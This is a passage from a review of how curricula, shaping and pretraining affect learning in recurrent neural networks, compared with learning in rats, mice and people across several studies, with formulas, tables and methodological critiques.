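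On the sequence task, the simple adaptive rule did about as well as the planner where the two could be compared, and it still worked where the step-by-step teacher failed. Tong and colleagues then applied the rule unchanged to artificial agents that had to follow a broken, winding odour trail for a single reward at the end. Without a curriculum, the agents never reached the end within the training limit of about 1,000 rounds. The rule was more effective than a step-by-step teacher or a random choice of levels. The researchers proposed the method for laboratory animals but had not tested it on them before publishing it.

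In adaptive training, a slow learner gets more easy trials than a fast one, so a later difference between them could come from the trials or from whatever made one of them slow. An experimenter could separate these causes by giving a second learner the exact sequence of trials that the adaptive procedure generated for the first.

### Using curricula to identify a learning rule

Different learning rules may benefit from different curricula. Kepple, Engelken and Rajan (2022) used this idea in *Curriculum Learning as a Tool to Uncover Learning Principles in the Brain* to work out how a network had learned. They trained recurrent networks of 350 units to report whether more pulses had arrived on the left or on the right. In the evidence task, pulses arrived for 2.4 seconds. In the delay task, they arrived for half a second, and the network then had to wait another half second before answering.

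Some networks learned only from errors in their output. The activity of others also had to encode the running difference between left and right pulses. The curricula gradually lengthened the evidence period or the delay, or reduced the difference between left and right pulses. A network moved to the next stage when it was correct on 75 per cent of test trials, and training stopped after 500 updates. The table gives the median number of updates needed to finish.

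| Curriculum | Evidence task, output only | Evidence task, running difference | Delay task, output only | Delay task, running difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 325 | 200 | none finished | none finished |
| Longer evidence | 190 | no significant gain | no benefit | no benefit |
| Smaller difference | 134 | no significant gain | no benefit | 226 |
| Longer delay | not applicable | not applicable | 154 | 150 |

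After training, the activity of every successful network varied along only one or two main directions, whatever the learning rule and curriculum, and the strongest of these followed the difference between left and right pulses. Kepple and colleagues could not identify the learning rule from these features, but a simple classifier using the training times under different curricula, with 20 networks per curriculum, identified it in more than 90 per cent of samples.

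This is useful but incomplete evidence about whether a curriculum changes the final solution. The researchers compared the number of main directions and what the strongest one encoded, but they did not search for fixed points or compare the networks' responses to unfamiliar inputs. Training was also limited to 500 updates, so "none finished" might only mean that learning was slow.

The results support Ger and Barak's proposal to use learning as a probe. Applying the method to animals would be harder, because the classifier had to choose between just two known rules, and a brain may use neither. Laboratories would also need to train groups of animals with different curricula and record how long each took. Kepple and colleagues point out that researchers seldom collect or publish such data.

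### Orders that hamper both networks and people

Elman's XOR example suggests that a training order can be made harmful by starting with cases that fit a simpler, wrong rule. Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, tried such an order on small feedforward networks and on 200 people. The participants saw a cloud of moving dots, mostly yellow or mostly blue, and had to press one of two keys. One key was correct for yellow dots moving up and blue dots moving down, and the second key was correct for yellow dots moving down and blue dots moving up.

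One group of 50 started with clear motion that gradually became noisier. A second group saw the same noise levels in random order, and a third always saw the noisiest motion. The fourth group saw mostly one colour in early trials and mostly the other in later trials, or mostly one direction of motion and then mostly the other. While nearly all the dots are yellow, a participant can respond to direction alone, but the same rule is wrong for blue dots.

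After 100 training trials, everyone took the same 16 noisy test trials. The networks had an equivalent task, with 10,000 simulations for each order.

| Training order | Networks above 65% on the test | People above 65% on the test | Networks after very long further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 11.5% | 60% | still accurate |
| Random difficulty | 1.1% | 40% | catch up |
| Always hard | 0% | 30% | catch up |
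| Separate combinations | 0% | 16% | stay at chance |

The last column shows whether the initial training changed the result or only the speed of learning. All the networks then trained further on hard examples of every combination. After 10,000 units of training time, a thousand times the length of the original curriculum, the networks that had started with random or constantly hard examples had caught up, but those that had started with separate combinations never did.

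These networks had only four hidden units, just enough to solve the task. Strittmatter and colleagues think that the units specialise in part of the task early on and cannot then reorganise. They cite earlier work in which an easy-to-hard order helped such small networks but made no significant difference to a deep one, so networks with spare units may not get stuck in this way.

People in the fourth group scored significantly lower than those in the easy-to-hard and random groups, but not significantly lower than those who always had hard trials. The order that hampered the networks therefore also hampered people at first. The experiment lasted only about five minutes and included no further training, so it cannot show whether the harm was permanent.

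A simple rule learned early can also be a useful first step if it is usually right. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as the shape of the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Over 240 trials, the share of exceptions rose from zero to a half for one group, fell from a half to zero for another, and stayed at a quarter for the third. In the test, 65 per cent of the first group followed both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 19 per cent of the second and 44 per cent of the third.

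Rubruck and colleagues also trained a small feedforward network on each participant's exact sequence of trials, and the three orders ranked as they had for the participants. The first group had just practised many exceptions, so its advantage could have come from recent practice. To test this, they gave every network the same 48 additional trials. The first group's advantage on exceptions over the constant mixture shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points, while the second group's disadvantage disappeared. In the networks, recent practice thus explained all of the second group's disadvantage but only part of the first group's advantage. The participants were not given these shared trials, so recent practice may account for some of their differences too.

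The order also affected the networks' activity. Rubruck and colleagues measured its dimensionality by the participation ratio

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3 if it is spread equally over three. It was 2.37 after the easy-to-hard order and 2.27 after the constant mixture. The difference is small, but it arose mainly because the easy-to-hard networks separated the two exceptions more clearly.

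In a second experiment, the networks first learned to sort other bugs, either by a single feature or by an XOR rule on two features. After the single-feature task, almost all their activity lay along one direction (a ratio of 1.09, compared with 2.93 after XOR). The easy-to-hard order then improved accuracy on the main task's exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after single-feature pretraining and by 1.8 after XOR. When the researchers kept the hidden layer fixed throughout and trained only the output weights, the benefit was nearly the same after both kinds of pretraining. The difference in benefit therefore depended on how pretraining had changed the hidden layer.

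The pattern was similar in 1,027 people. The easy-to-hard order raised the share who used the rule and its exceptions in the last block from 42 to 79 per cent after single-feature pretraining, and from 51 to 73 per cent after XOR pretraining. Pretraining alone did not significantly change their overall test accuracy, so its effect showed only in how much the later order mattered. But both people and networks had only 240 trials on the main task, and many were still making mistakes on the exceptions when training ended. Pretraining may therefore have changed only how quickly they could learn the exceptions under each order.

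## Networks pretrained on skills that animals already have

Before its first training session, a laboratory animal has already had to remember things, judge how long events last and cope with changes in its surroundings. Experimenters can try to give a network a similar background by training it on general skills before the animal's task. Two research groups have done this for tasks that rats perform, and both found that pretrained networks behaved more like rats than other networks did. In one study, pretraining helped the networks earn more reward. The more telling result came from the other study, where pretraining gave the networks a habit that makes rats less accurate.

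### A task about how long to wait

Mah, Schiereck and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct value computations support rapid sequential decisions*, trained 291 rats to wait for water. A rat starts a trial by poking its nose into a central port, where it hears a tone whose pitch indicates whether the offer is 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 microlitres. A light then marks the side port where the water may arrive. The delay is unpredictable and averages 2.5 seconds, and on 15 to 25 per cent of trials no water comes. The rat can give up at any time by poking the opposite port, and then start a new trial. Experimenters use the trials without water to measure how long the rat is willing to wait.

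The offers also come in blocks, which change without any signal after 40 completed trials. Low blocks offer 5, 10 or 20 microlitres, high blocks offer 20, 40 or 80, and the mixed blocks that always come between them offer all five sizes. Because every block includes offers of 20 microlitres, experimenters can compare how long a rat waits for the same offer in low and high blocks.

Giving up is sensible because some offers are withheld. The delays follow an exponential distribution, so if the water were certain to come, its chance of arriving in the next moment would be the same however long the rat had waited. But with 20 per cent of offers withheld, the probability that no water is coming rises from 20 per cent at the start to about 40 per cent after 2.5 seconds and 65 per cent after 5 seconds.

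Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, adapted the task for recurrent networks. They give the optimal waiting time as

t* = λ[log(R·p_r) − log(R_av·λ)]

Here R is the size of the offer, p_r is the probability that the reward will come (0.8 in their version), λ is the mean delay, and R_av is the average reward per second in the current block. One way to derive this formula is to calculate, from the start of the trial, the expected rate of reward from waiting at time t, which is (R·p_r/λ)e^(−t/λ). This rate falls over time, and once it reaches R_av, the time is better spent on new trials. R_av is higher in a rich block, so the rate reaches it sooner.

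For an offer of 20, the formula gives a wait of 2.9 seconds if the block yields 2 units of reward per second, and 1.2 seconds if it yields 4. Doubling the block's average reward shortens the wait by 1.7 seconds, and doubling the offer lengthens it by the same amount.

Mah and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which takes into account that an animal still waiting has not yet received its reward. Without a scaling factor that they fit to each rat, it is

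t* = λ log[p_r/(1 − p_r) · (R − R_av·λ)/(R_av·λ)]

In the same example, this gives longer waits of 6.2 and 3.5 seconds, and the wait is again shorter in the rich block. Strictly, the formula holds only if the average reward stays constant for the foreseeable future, but in this task it changes with every block. Mah and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a useful description of the rats' behavior, but not necessarily as the best possible strategy.

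The rats waited less in rich surroundings, by about 10 per cent for the 20-microlitre offer. An animal could do this by keeping a running average of recent rewards, or by inferring from the offers which block it is in and using a fixed value for that block. An offer of 5 microlitres rules out a high block. Each of the three small offers is 5/3 times as likely in a low block as in a mixed one, so four small offers in a row raise the odds of a low block over a mixed one nearly eightfold.

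The waiting times fitted the second account better. In mixed blocks, 87 per cent of the rats waited about equally long for an offer of 20 whether the previous offer had been larger or smaller. If they had used a running average to decide how long to wait, the previous offer would have made a difference. A running average did affect how quickly most rats started their next trial.

### Reward-trained networks as models of orbitofrontal cortex

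The network of Hocker and colleagues has two recurrent layers. One represents the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps to track the value of outcomes, and the other represents the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions. Both layers consist of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which have trainable gates. At each step, the network receives its previous action and reward. At the start of a trial, it also receives a brief signal with the size of the offer. It outputs a probability of waiting and an estimate V of the reward still to come.

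Nobody supplies the right waiting time. The network learns by a method called advantage actor-critic, which compares what happened with what the network had estimated. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, the comparison is

A = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received. If A is positive, the action turned out better than the estimate, and training makes it more probable in that situation. If A is negative, training makes it less probable. An extra term in the loss rewards some randomness, so that the network continues to try both waiting and leaving. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* also used a network that estimates value to guide learning, as a closer match to how animals learn.

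Such a network learns at two speeds. Its weights change slowly, but these changes can produce recurrent activity that tracks recent rewards and adjusts the next choice without further weight changes. This combination is called meta-reinforcement learning, and there is some evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex works in a comparable way.

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, trained mice and networks to choose between two sides, one of which was more likely to offer a reward. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. They held the networks' weights fixed during each session of 500 trials, so the networks could follow these changes only through their activity. In the mice, they used light to block an enzyme needed to strengthen synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex. Over 30 sessions, five treated mice were slower than five controls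 to learn to follow recent rewards. In mice that had already mastered the task, the same treatment did not disrupt choices from trial to trial, although silencing the area did.

This supports the division between slow changes in synapses and fast changes in activity. It is not evidence that the brain changes its synapses by backpropagation, and Hattori and colleagues say they did not intend their network as an accurate model of the brain. They also avoided LSTM units because biological neurons lack the built-in gates of these units. The waiting-task network uses LSTM units, so some of its memory may come from a mechanism that rats don't have.

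### Four preliminary tasks

Hocker and colleagues broke the waiting task into four simpler computations that a rat might already be able to do: holding something in memory, counting elapsed time, integrating stimuli over time, and inferring a hidden state. The signal for the offer is brief, so the network has to hold it in memory during the wait. It also has to track how long it has waited. Integration and inference can help it estimate how rich in reward its surroundings are.

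They call this phase "kindergarten". Unlike the waiting task, it gives the networks correct answers to learn from. The networks learn to reproduce target outputs and to report the probability of each block, which is the hidden state. They then go through the same kind of shaping as the rats, practising first with no offers withheld, then with 20 per cent withheld, and finally with the hidden blocks.

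The rats' shaping was much more gradual. In the first of eight stages, a rat had to keep its nose in the central port for only 5 milliseconds, and the requirement rose by one millisecond after each success until it reached one second. Later stages added the other offers one at a time, then short delays, then unpredictable delays with some offers withheld. The last stage introduced the blocks, and the rats' waiting times gradually became sensitive to them during that stage.

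Hocker and colleagues compared networks trained with both kindergarten and shaping, with shaping alone, and with neither. The networks with kindergarten earned reward at a higher rate. They also waited longer for larger offers, in proportion to the logarithm of the offer, and waited less for an offer of 20 in high blocks than in low ones, as the rats did.

Networks trained with the simpler curricula either ignored the blocks or waited longer in high-reward blocks, whereas rats wait less in them. The networks may have waited longer because they first learned to wait longer for larger rewards, and a run of large rewards then also lengthened their wait for the current offer. Pretraining on irrelevant tasks did not produce rat-like behaviour either, so extra practice alone probably does not explain the benefit of kindergarten.

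### Attractors that appear before the task does

The researchers then looked for fixed points and slow points, where activity barely changes, in the trained networks. They examined each layer's activity along its two main directions, which in many networks accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance. The geometry varied across 46 networks, but those that had been through kindergarten shared a pattern in the layer modelling the orbitofrontal cortex. This layer had a point attractor in low blocks, either a point attractor or a line of them in high blocks, and a saddle in mixed blocks.

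This arrangement suits the task because every mixed block is followed by a low or a high one, and activity can escape from a saddle. A few informative offers could therefore push the state towards the matching attractor, much as a pulse moves the flip-flop networks of Sussillo and Barak from one memory to another. The striatal layer also had point attractors, and their location shifted with the probability of waiting.

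The pattern did not appear in networks trained on simpler curricula, which also had significantly fewer attractors, saddles and similar features. Hocker and colleagues counted these features at successive stages and found that the number in the orbitofrontal layer grew sharply during kindergarten, before the network was trained on the waiting task. Training on the target task then consolidated them.

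Counting features in a view along the two main directions can miss structure in the others. The networks without kindergarten also earned less reward, so they may have had fewer features only because they were at an earlier stage of learning the task.

### Earlier training or the present objective

A larger difficulty is that kindergarten never quite ended. While the networks trained on the waiting task, the four preliminary tasks remained in the loss as regularizers, meaning extra terms that constrain the solution. In outline, the networks with kindergarten were reducing

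E_total = E_waiting + β(E_memory + E_counting + E_integration + E_inference)

where β stands for the weight of the extra terms, and the networks without it were reducing E_waiting alone. The two groups therefore differed in their final training as well as in their history. The attractors that formed during kindergarten may have survived because earlier training left a lasting trace, or because the loss still required them.

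The inference task makes this especially important because its targets specify the current block, which the waiting task indicates only indirectly through offers and rewards. Training a network to keep reporting the block strongly favors a representation of it, whatever the network learned first.

Separating the two explanations takes four groups of networks:

| | Preliminary tasks absent from the final loss | Preliminary tasks kept in the final loss |
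|---|---|---|
| No earlier practice on them | Shaping alone | Extra tasks begin together with the waiting task |
| Earlier practice on them | Kindergarten ends before the waiting task | Kindergarten continues as a regularizer |

The 2024 paper mainly compares the top left with the bottom right. If networks in the bottom left also respond to the blocks as rats do, and keep doing so through a long final stage, their training history is responsible. If networks in the top right respond this way, the extra objectives are enough without that history. Both could be true, since there may be more than one way to reach the same attractors.

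The work also appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Compositional pretraining improves computational efficiency and matches animal behaviour on complex tasks*. Its abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted, presents the method as a principled way to identify useful component tasks and build them into training. Whether the benefit comes from the order or from the extra objectives hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters a great deal for a claim about path dependence.

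Other studies separate the stages more strictly. In *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors*, Barak and Xu first pretrained a network's internal connections without reference to a particular navigation task, then used reward to train only its output. The pretraining shaped the network's attractors. In this design, the final objective could not have created the attractors, but their survival is expected because the second stage does not change the connections that produce them.

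*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* applies a similar idea to movement. The network first learns to move a simulated arm across a broad workspace, as an animal does long before an experiment, and can then learn new tasks by changing only its task-input layer. Pretraining made its activity more like that of biological circuits. This helps in building better models of motor cortex, but the method again preserves what the network learned first.

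Some pretraining studies measure only the speed of learning. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, networks learned three complex choice tasks in fewer trials after practising a standard choice task, and in fewer still after also practising a risky one. Lee and colleagues explain this kind of effect in their theory of shaping.

Even with the confound removed, the waiting task would be a weak test of whether networks share the rats' history. Waiting less in a rich block is roughly optimal, so anything that helps a network learn the task well will also make it more rat-like. Hocker and colleagues also derived the preliminary tasks from the waiting task, not from a record of what young rats do. A mistake that rats make and directly trained networks avoid would be better evidence.

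### Rats that stop using what they know after an error

Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues (2020), in *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions*, describe such a mistake. Their rats heard a mixture of a high and a low tone and had to choose the left or right port according to which tone was louder. The pattern of correct answers changed every 200 trials. The correct side was the same as on the previous trial 70 per cent of the time in repeating blocks and 20 per cent of the time in alternating blocks.

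All ten rats in the main group learned to use this. They tended to repeat their last choice after a series of correct repetitions and to switch after a series of correct alternations. The tendency grew over five to ten trials and helped most when the tones were hard to tell apart. But it almost vanished after a single error, however long the preceding series had been.

The rats still remembered the pattern, because their tendency to follow it returned at nearly its earlier strength as soon as they made another correct choice. The five-second penalty pause after each error does not explain the interruption, because the interruption also occurred with shorter pauses. Surprise does not explain it either, because a correct response that broke the pattern did not cause it.

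This habit wastes information, because with only two ports, a rat that chose left and got nothing can conclude that right was correct. In a repeating block, it should then favour right on the next trial as confidently as if it had just chosen right and received water. The rats were correct on 76 per cent of trials after a correct choice and 72 per cent after an error.

Molano-Mazon, Hermoso-Mendizabal and de la Rocha (2019), in *RNNs develop history biases in an expectation-guided two-alternative forced choice task*, found that recurrent networks trained on the same kind of task develop tendencies to repeat or alternate like those of the rats. Molano-Mazón, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent networks endowed with structural priors explain suboptimal animal behavior*, report that directly trained networks, unlike the rats, readily learn to use the pattern after errors as well as after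 correct choices, and so outperform them.

Direct training also gave networks a better strategy than the animals' in the two-sided task of Hattori and colleagues. In this task, a reward placed on one side stays there until the animal collects it. A side with a 10 per cent chance of being loaded on each trial has a 61 per cent chance of holding a reward after nine trials, slightly more than the 60 per cent chance of a new reward on the better side. The networks learned to exploit this by alternating their choices, but the mice apparently did not.

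### Why the habit makes sense with more than two options

Molano-Mazón and colleagues propose that the rats' habit comes from an environment where success is much more informative than failure. An animal that looks in one of ten places and finds food knows where the food was. If it finds nothing, the food could have been in any of the other nine.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the correct option stays the same from one trial to the next with 70 per cent probability, and otherwise moves to one of the others at random. The table gives the probability that an animal's best guess on the next trial is right if its only evidence is whether its last choice was correct.

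| Number of options | Best guess after a correct choice | Best guess after an error | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 10 | 70% | 10.7% | 10% |

With ten options, an animal loses almost nothing by ignoring the pattern of repeating answers after an error, because it does not know which answer to repeat. It should still keep the pattern in memory, because an error does not mean that answers have stopped repeating, and the pattern is as useful as before once the animal next succeeds. With two options this reasoning fails, because the animal can infer the correct side from an error.

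To test the idea, Molano-Mazón and colleagues pretrained networks on a task with more than two options. These networks developed the same habit as the rats and stopped using the pattern to guide their choices after an error. Their activity still encoded the pattern accurately, whatever the outcome of the last trial. But after an error, the network's dynamics changed, temporarily separating the decision about the stimulus from the accumulated evidence about the sequence. If the rats' brains work the same way, recordings should show an intact representation of the pattern even on trials when it has no influence on behaviour.

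This is stronger evidence for the role of earlier training than the waiting task provides. The pretraining led to a specific error that follows from the structure of the earlier environment, and to a prediction about the activity behind that error. If it had simply made the networks better at everything, they would have become less like the rats.

The rats' behaviour also fits the idea that they had the habit before training. Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues trained another nine rats on sequences without any pattern. These rats still tended to follow recent repetitions and alternations, though more weakly, and errors interrupted this tendency in the same way. The task had given them no reason to learn either behaviour.

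It is less clear why the habit lasts. The rats in the main group completed an average of about 56,000 trials each, and every rat showed the interruption. They may have been unable to unlearn the habit, but they also had little to gain from doing so. Errors made up roughly a quarter of trials, so raising accuracy after an error from 72 to 76 per cent would have improved their overall score by only about one percentage point. Such a small benefit produces a weak learning signal, so an old habit can persist for a long time without being permanent. One could test this by making the pattern more reliable or the tones harder to distinguish, so that ignoring the pattern would lower accuracy more, and checking whether rats and pretrained networks give up the habit at similar rates.

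The networks also cannot show how the rats acquired this habit. Molano-Mazón and colleagues describe it as a structural prior, a built-in expectation that evolved to suit natural environments, as distinct from an animal's individual experience. Pretraining a network can stand for either evolution or experience. If the habit evolved, rats should show it whatever tasks they meet early in life. If it comes from experience, rats that grow up with only two-option problems should learn to use their errors. To test this, researchers would have to control the animals' early training, as *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* does with mice on a different task.

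## Networks and mice given different first sub-tasks

In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025) varied the first sub-task for both recurrent networks and mice, then trained all of them on the same odour-timing task. One sub-task was part of the final task, but the mice that practised only this part later made one particular mistake. *Nature Neuroscience* has since published the study, according to University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026). The numbers here come from the May 2025 preprint, and the final ones may differ.

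### Two odours and three kinds of trial

In each trial, a mouse smells the same odour twice, 3 seconds apart. Each presentation lasts either 2 seconds (short) or 5 seconds (long). If the two durations differ, the mouse can earn water by licking a spout within 3 seconds of the end of the second odour. If both are short, it must not lick. Licking before the second odour starts is always an error. Each block of four trials contains one short-long, one long-short and two short-short trials in random order.

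Because there are no long-long trials, the mouse doesn't have to compare the durations. It should lick whenever either odour is long, but only after the second odour ends. Bigus, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Medial entorhinal cortex mediates learning of context-dependent interval timing behavior*, introduced the task and modelled the licking of 30 mice. They concluded that mice probably use the long odour as a signal to lick, while timing both odours.

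In standard shaping, mice practise only on short-long and long-short trials. At first, water arrives automatically after the second odour. Then the mice have to lick for it, and finally they also have to avoid licking during the first odour and the gap. Shaping took an average of 16 sessions in the 2024 study. The mice learn to respond after the second odour, but they don't need to tell short from long until short-short trials begin.

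Practising only short-long trials makes it easier to learn a wrong rule, because the long odour always comes second. The table compares three rules that all work on these trials.

| Rule | Works on long-short trials | Correct on the full task | Share of available water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lick after the second odour | yes | 50% | all |
| Lick after any long odour | no, licks too early | 75% | half |
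| Lick after the second odour if either was long | yes | 100% | all |

Standard shaping therefore rules out "lick after any long odour", but shaping on short-long trials alone does not.

### Four training histories for the networks

The networks had 128 units and two noisy inputs, one to mark the start of a trial and one that was on whenever the odour would be. With ξ for random noise in each unit and x for the inputs, the state changed at each step according to

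h(t + 1) = 0.8 h(t) + 0.2 tanh(Wh(t) + Ux(t) + b + ξ(t))

Each 20-second trial took 200 steps. Without input, a unit's activity would fall to about 1 per cent of its initial level after two seconds, so the network needed feedback to carry information across the three-second gap. The network was trained to respond only on short-long and long-short trials, and only in the three seconds after the second odour.

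Bowler and colleagues trained every network for 1,000 blocks of four trials, using the Adam optimizer. Shaping replaced the first 300 blocks in the shaped networks, so they had the same total training as unshaped networks but less practice on the full task. The table shows the number of trials of each type, assuming standard shaping used its two types equally often.

| Shaping | Networks | Short-long trials | Long-short trials | Short-short trials | Performance on the full task |
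|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | early responses on long-short trials |
| Both types | 12 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,400 | reliable |
| Short-long only | 10 | 1,900 | 700 | 1,400 | no significant improvement over no shaping |
| Long-short only | 11 | 700 | 1,900 | 1,400 | good in some networks, poor in many |

The amount of practice does not explain these results, because all three shaped groups had the same number of short-short trials and the same number of trials that required a response. Extra practice on the difficult long-short trials was not enough either, since the networks that had the most did worse as a group than those shaped on both types.

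The networks shaped on short-long trials learned to respond after any long odour, and 700 blocks of the full task did not correct this. Their performance levelled off at about the same level as that of unshaped networks, so this shaping did not help, but it did not clearly do harm. Other first tasks may do harm, since Bowler (2024) reports that pretraining on a simple cue-and-response task impaired later learning of the odour task in *Effect of experience on context-dependent learning in recurrent networks*, an earlier conference abstract from the same project.

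### Why unshaped networks respond too early

To find out how the networks worked, Bowler and colleagues searched for fixed points separately with the odour input on and off. In unshaped networks, the odour pulled the activity towards a fixed point in the region that produces a response. When the odour stopped, the activity drifted back towards the opposite end of its range. The longer the odour lasted, the more likely a response became.

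A single quantity a that rises during the odour and fades afterwards shows why this fails on long-short trials. Let s be 1 while the odour is on and 0 otherwise, and let

da/dt = (s − a)/5

with time in seconds. Starting from zero, a reaches these levels:

| Trial | After the first odour | After the second odour |
|---|---|---|
| Short-short | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Short-long | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Long-short | 0.63 | 0.56 |

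If the network responds whenever a exceeds 0.5, it responds correctly on short-short and short-long trials but wrongly responds during the first odour of long-short trials. No other threshold solves the problem, because on long-short trials a is higher after the first odour than after the second. If a rises and fades four times more slowly, with 20 in place of 5 in the equation, it is higher after the second odour (0.27) than after the first (0.22), but these levels are close enough for noise to cause errors.

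The unshaped networks made the same kind of mistake. On long-short trials, noise often pushed their activity too far towards the fixed point during the first odour. The false response was larger when the activity came closer to that point. Some false responses were as large as correct ones, so no threshold could separate the two.

### A limit cycle and a separate fixed point

Networks shaped on both trial types had a limit cycle when the odour was off. An odour pulled the activity away from this loop towards a fixed point, and the output was strongest as the activity returned to the loop after the odour ended. The first odour determined the network's state when the second began, and so whether the network responded. It did not respond to two short odours, but when Bowler and colleagues lengthened the second, it began to respond at a duration somewhere between 2.8 and 3.5 seconds. When they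 left out the first odour, the network did not respond.

Both the limit cycle and the fixed point were present after the 300 blocks of shaping, before the networks had trained on any short-short trials. At that stage, activity on short-short trials still moved in the direction that produces a response. Training on the full task needed to make only a small change, flattening the loop and reducing this movement.

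The loop may arise partly because short-long and long-short trials both last ten seconds from the start of the first odour to the end of the second. A network can therefore use a single clock to time its response on both, but not a rule tied to the long odour. For short-long trials alone, a network could also use a clock, but responding when the long odour ends is simpler.

Limit cycles can also arise without shaping, so finding one in a trained network is not by itself evidence of the network's training history. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that networks trained on a memory task typically settled at stable fixed points if the trial ended with the response. When the trial continued for just 30 milliseconds after the response, most networks learned limit cycles instead and performed about equally well.

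### Decoding elapsed time across trial types

If a network uses the same clock on every trial, a classifier trained to read the time on one type of trial should also work on the others. Bowler and colleagues trained linear classifiers to estimate the elapsed time to the nearest second from the activity on, for example, long-short trials, then tested them on short-long and short-short trials. The classifiers did better on networks shaped on both types than on unshaped networks, within a trial type (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴) and especially across types (p = 1.3 × 10⁻²³).

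The preprint does not give the average errors in seconds, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge from these numbers. The second p value is implausibly small for 24 networks. Two groups of 12 would have to differ by almost 20 standard deviations to produce it, so the test probably counted several measurements from each network as independent.

The activity of the shaped networks was also less "tangled". Tangling is high when two similar states move in very different directions, because a little noise can then send the network down the wrong path. With x for the state and ẋ for its rate of change, the tangling at time t is

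Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The difference between the groups was significant but less striking (p = 0.02). The first three main directions also accounted for more of the activity in the shaped networks.

### Different solutions or different success

These networks meet part of the test for path dependence. Shaped and unshaped networks had equal total training, and all spent their last 700 blocks on the full task. Their starting weights, noise and trial order differed, but these alone are unlikely to explain a consistent difference between groups of 12 networks.

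However, the networks did not perform equally well, so the results show that training history can determine whether a network reaches a good solution. They do not show that it can lead two equally good networks to solve the task differently.

Only some of the networks shaped on long-short trials alone succeeded, although they all shared the same training history. The successful ones had ring-shaped activity common to all three trial types, like the networks shaped on both types, and the unsuccessful ones did not. In this experiment, shaping seems to have changed the odds of finding a single good solution, while the starting weights and noise determined which networks succeeded when the odds were intermediate.

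It is unclear whether the unshaped networks would eventually have found the same solution. Their error had almost stopped changing by the end of training, but the learning rate was only 0.00001, so they may still have been improving very slowly. Training them ten times as long would help to distinguish a permanent failure from a long plateau.

### Mice that kept licking after a long odour

Bowler and colleagues then shaped four mice on short-long trials only and compared them with 16 mice given the standard shaping. They chose this sub-task because the networks predicted that it would lead mice to lick mistakenly after any long odour, including the first odour of long-short trials. The four mice kept making this mistake over eight days on the full task, and by the end their overall performance was significantly worse than the other group's (p = 0.002).

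A mouse that follows the rule perfectly answers 75 per cent of trials correctly, and all its errors are on long-short trials. This is the preprint's figure for what the rule can achieve, not the four mice's average score. A mouse's errors on each trial type are more informative about the rule it follows than its overall score, which is a poor guide because the 26 mice in the 2024 study averaged only 72.7 per cent in their eighth session despite standard shaping.

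Even mice given standard shaping have some tendency to lick after a long odour. When Bigus and colleagues introduced short-short trials, accuracy on long-short trials fell from 86 to 57 per cent, mostly because the mice licked too early. Practice on short-long trials may therefore strengthen an existing impulse, which mice practise resisting during standard shaping.

A mouse that makes this mistake, licking after any long odour, earns water on only one trial in four, half of what it could get, because correct short-short trials bring no water. The rats that ignored a pattern after errors lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. A lack of incentive is therefore a less convincing explanation for these mice than for the rats.

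The mice may have had trouble discovering the better strategy. After a long first odour, waiting one or two seconds before licking is no better than licking at once. To do better, a mouse has to wait out the whole three-second gap and then lick after the second odour. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple learner that is penalised for effort and rewarded only when its action is close to a target. It can settle on making almost no effort, because small changes bring no reward, and a curriculum can help it avoid this poor solution. A mouse that already gets some water from a simple rule may be in a similar position.

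Eight days are too few to show that the mice were permanently stuck, since at 100 trials a day they had only about 200 long-short trials. They also had surgery to implant recording probes after shaping and before the full task, whereas the mice with standard shaping had the surgery after learning the full task. The surgery could have slowed learning, though it would not obviously cause this particular mistake on its own.

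Learners who start with a simple rule can still learn its exceptions later. When Rubruck and colleagues made the exceptions to a rule steadily more frequent, 87.5 per cent of people followed the rule alone in the second block, but by the fifth block 70.8 per cent followed both the rule and its exceptions. But the mice met long-short trials all at once, and these stayed at a quarter of all trials. An experimenter could raise their share gradually to a half and see whether the early licking disappears. If it does, the harm would depend on the next stage of training as well as the first.

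### Recordings from the entorhinal cortex

Bowler and colleagues recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex, a densely interconnected area near the hippocampus. Many of its neurons are "time cells", which fire at particular moments in a trial. Bigus and colleagues had shown that mice need this area to learn the odour task. When the researchers silenced the area during training, 15 mice improved only from 57 to 59 per cent, while 16 controls reached 73 per cent. But silencing it in seven mice that had already learned the task did not lower their performance.

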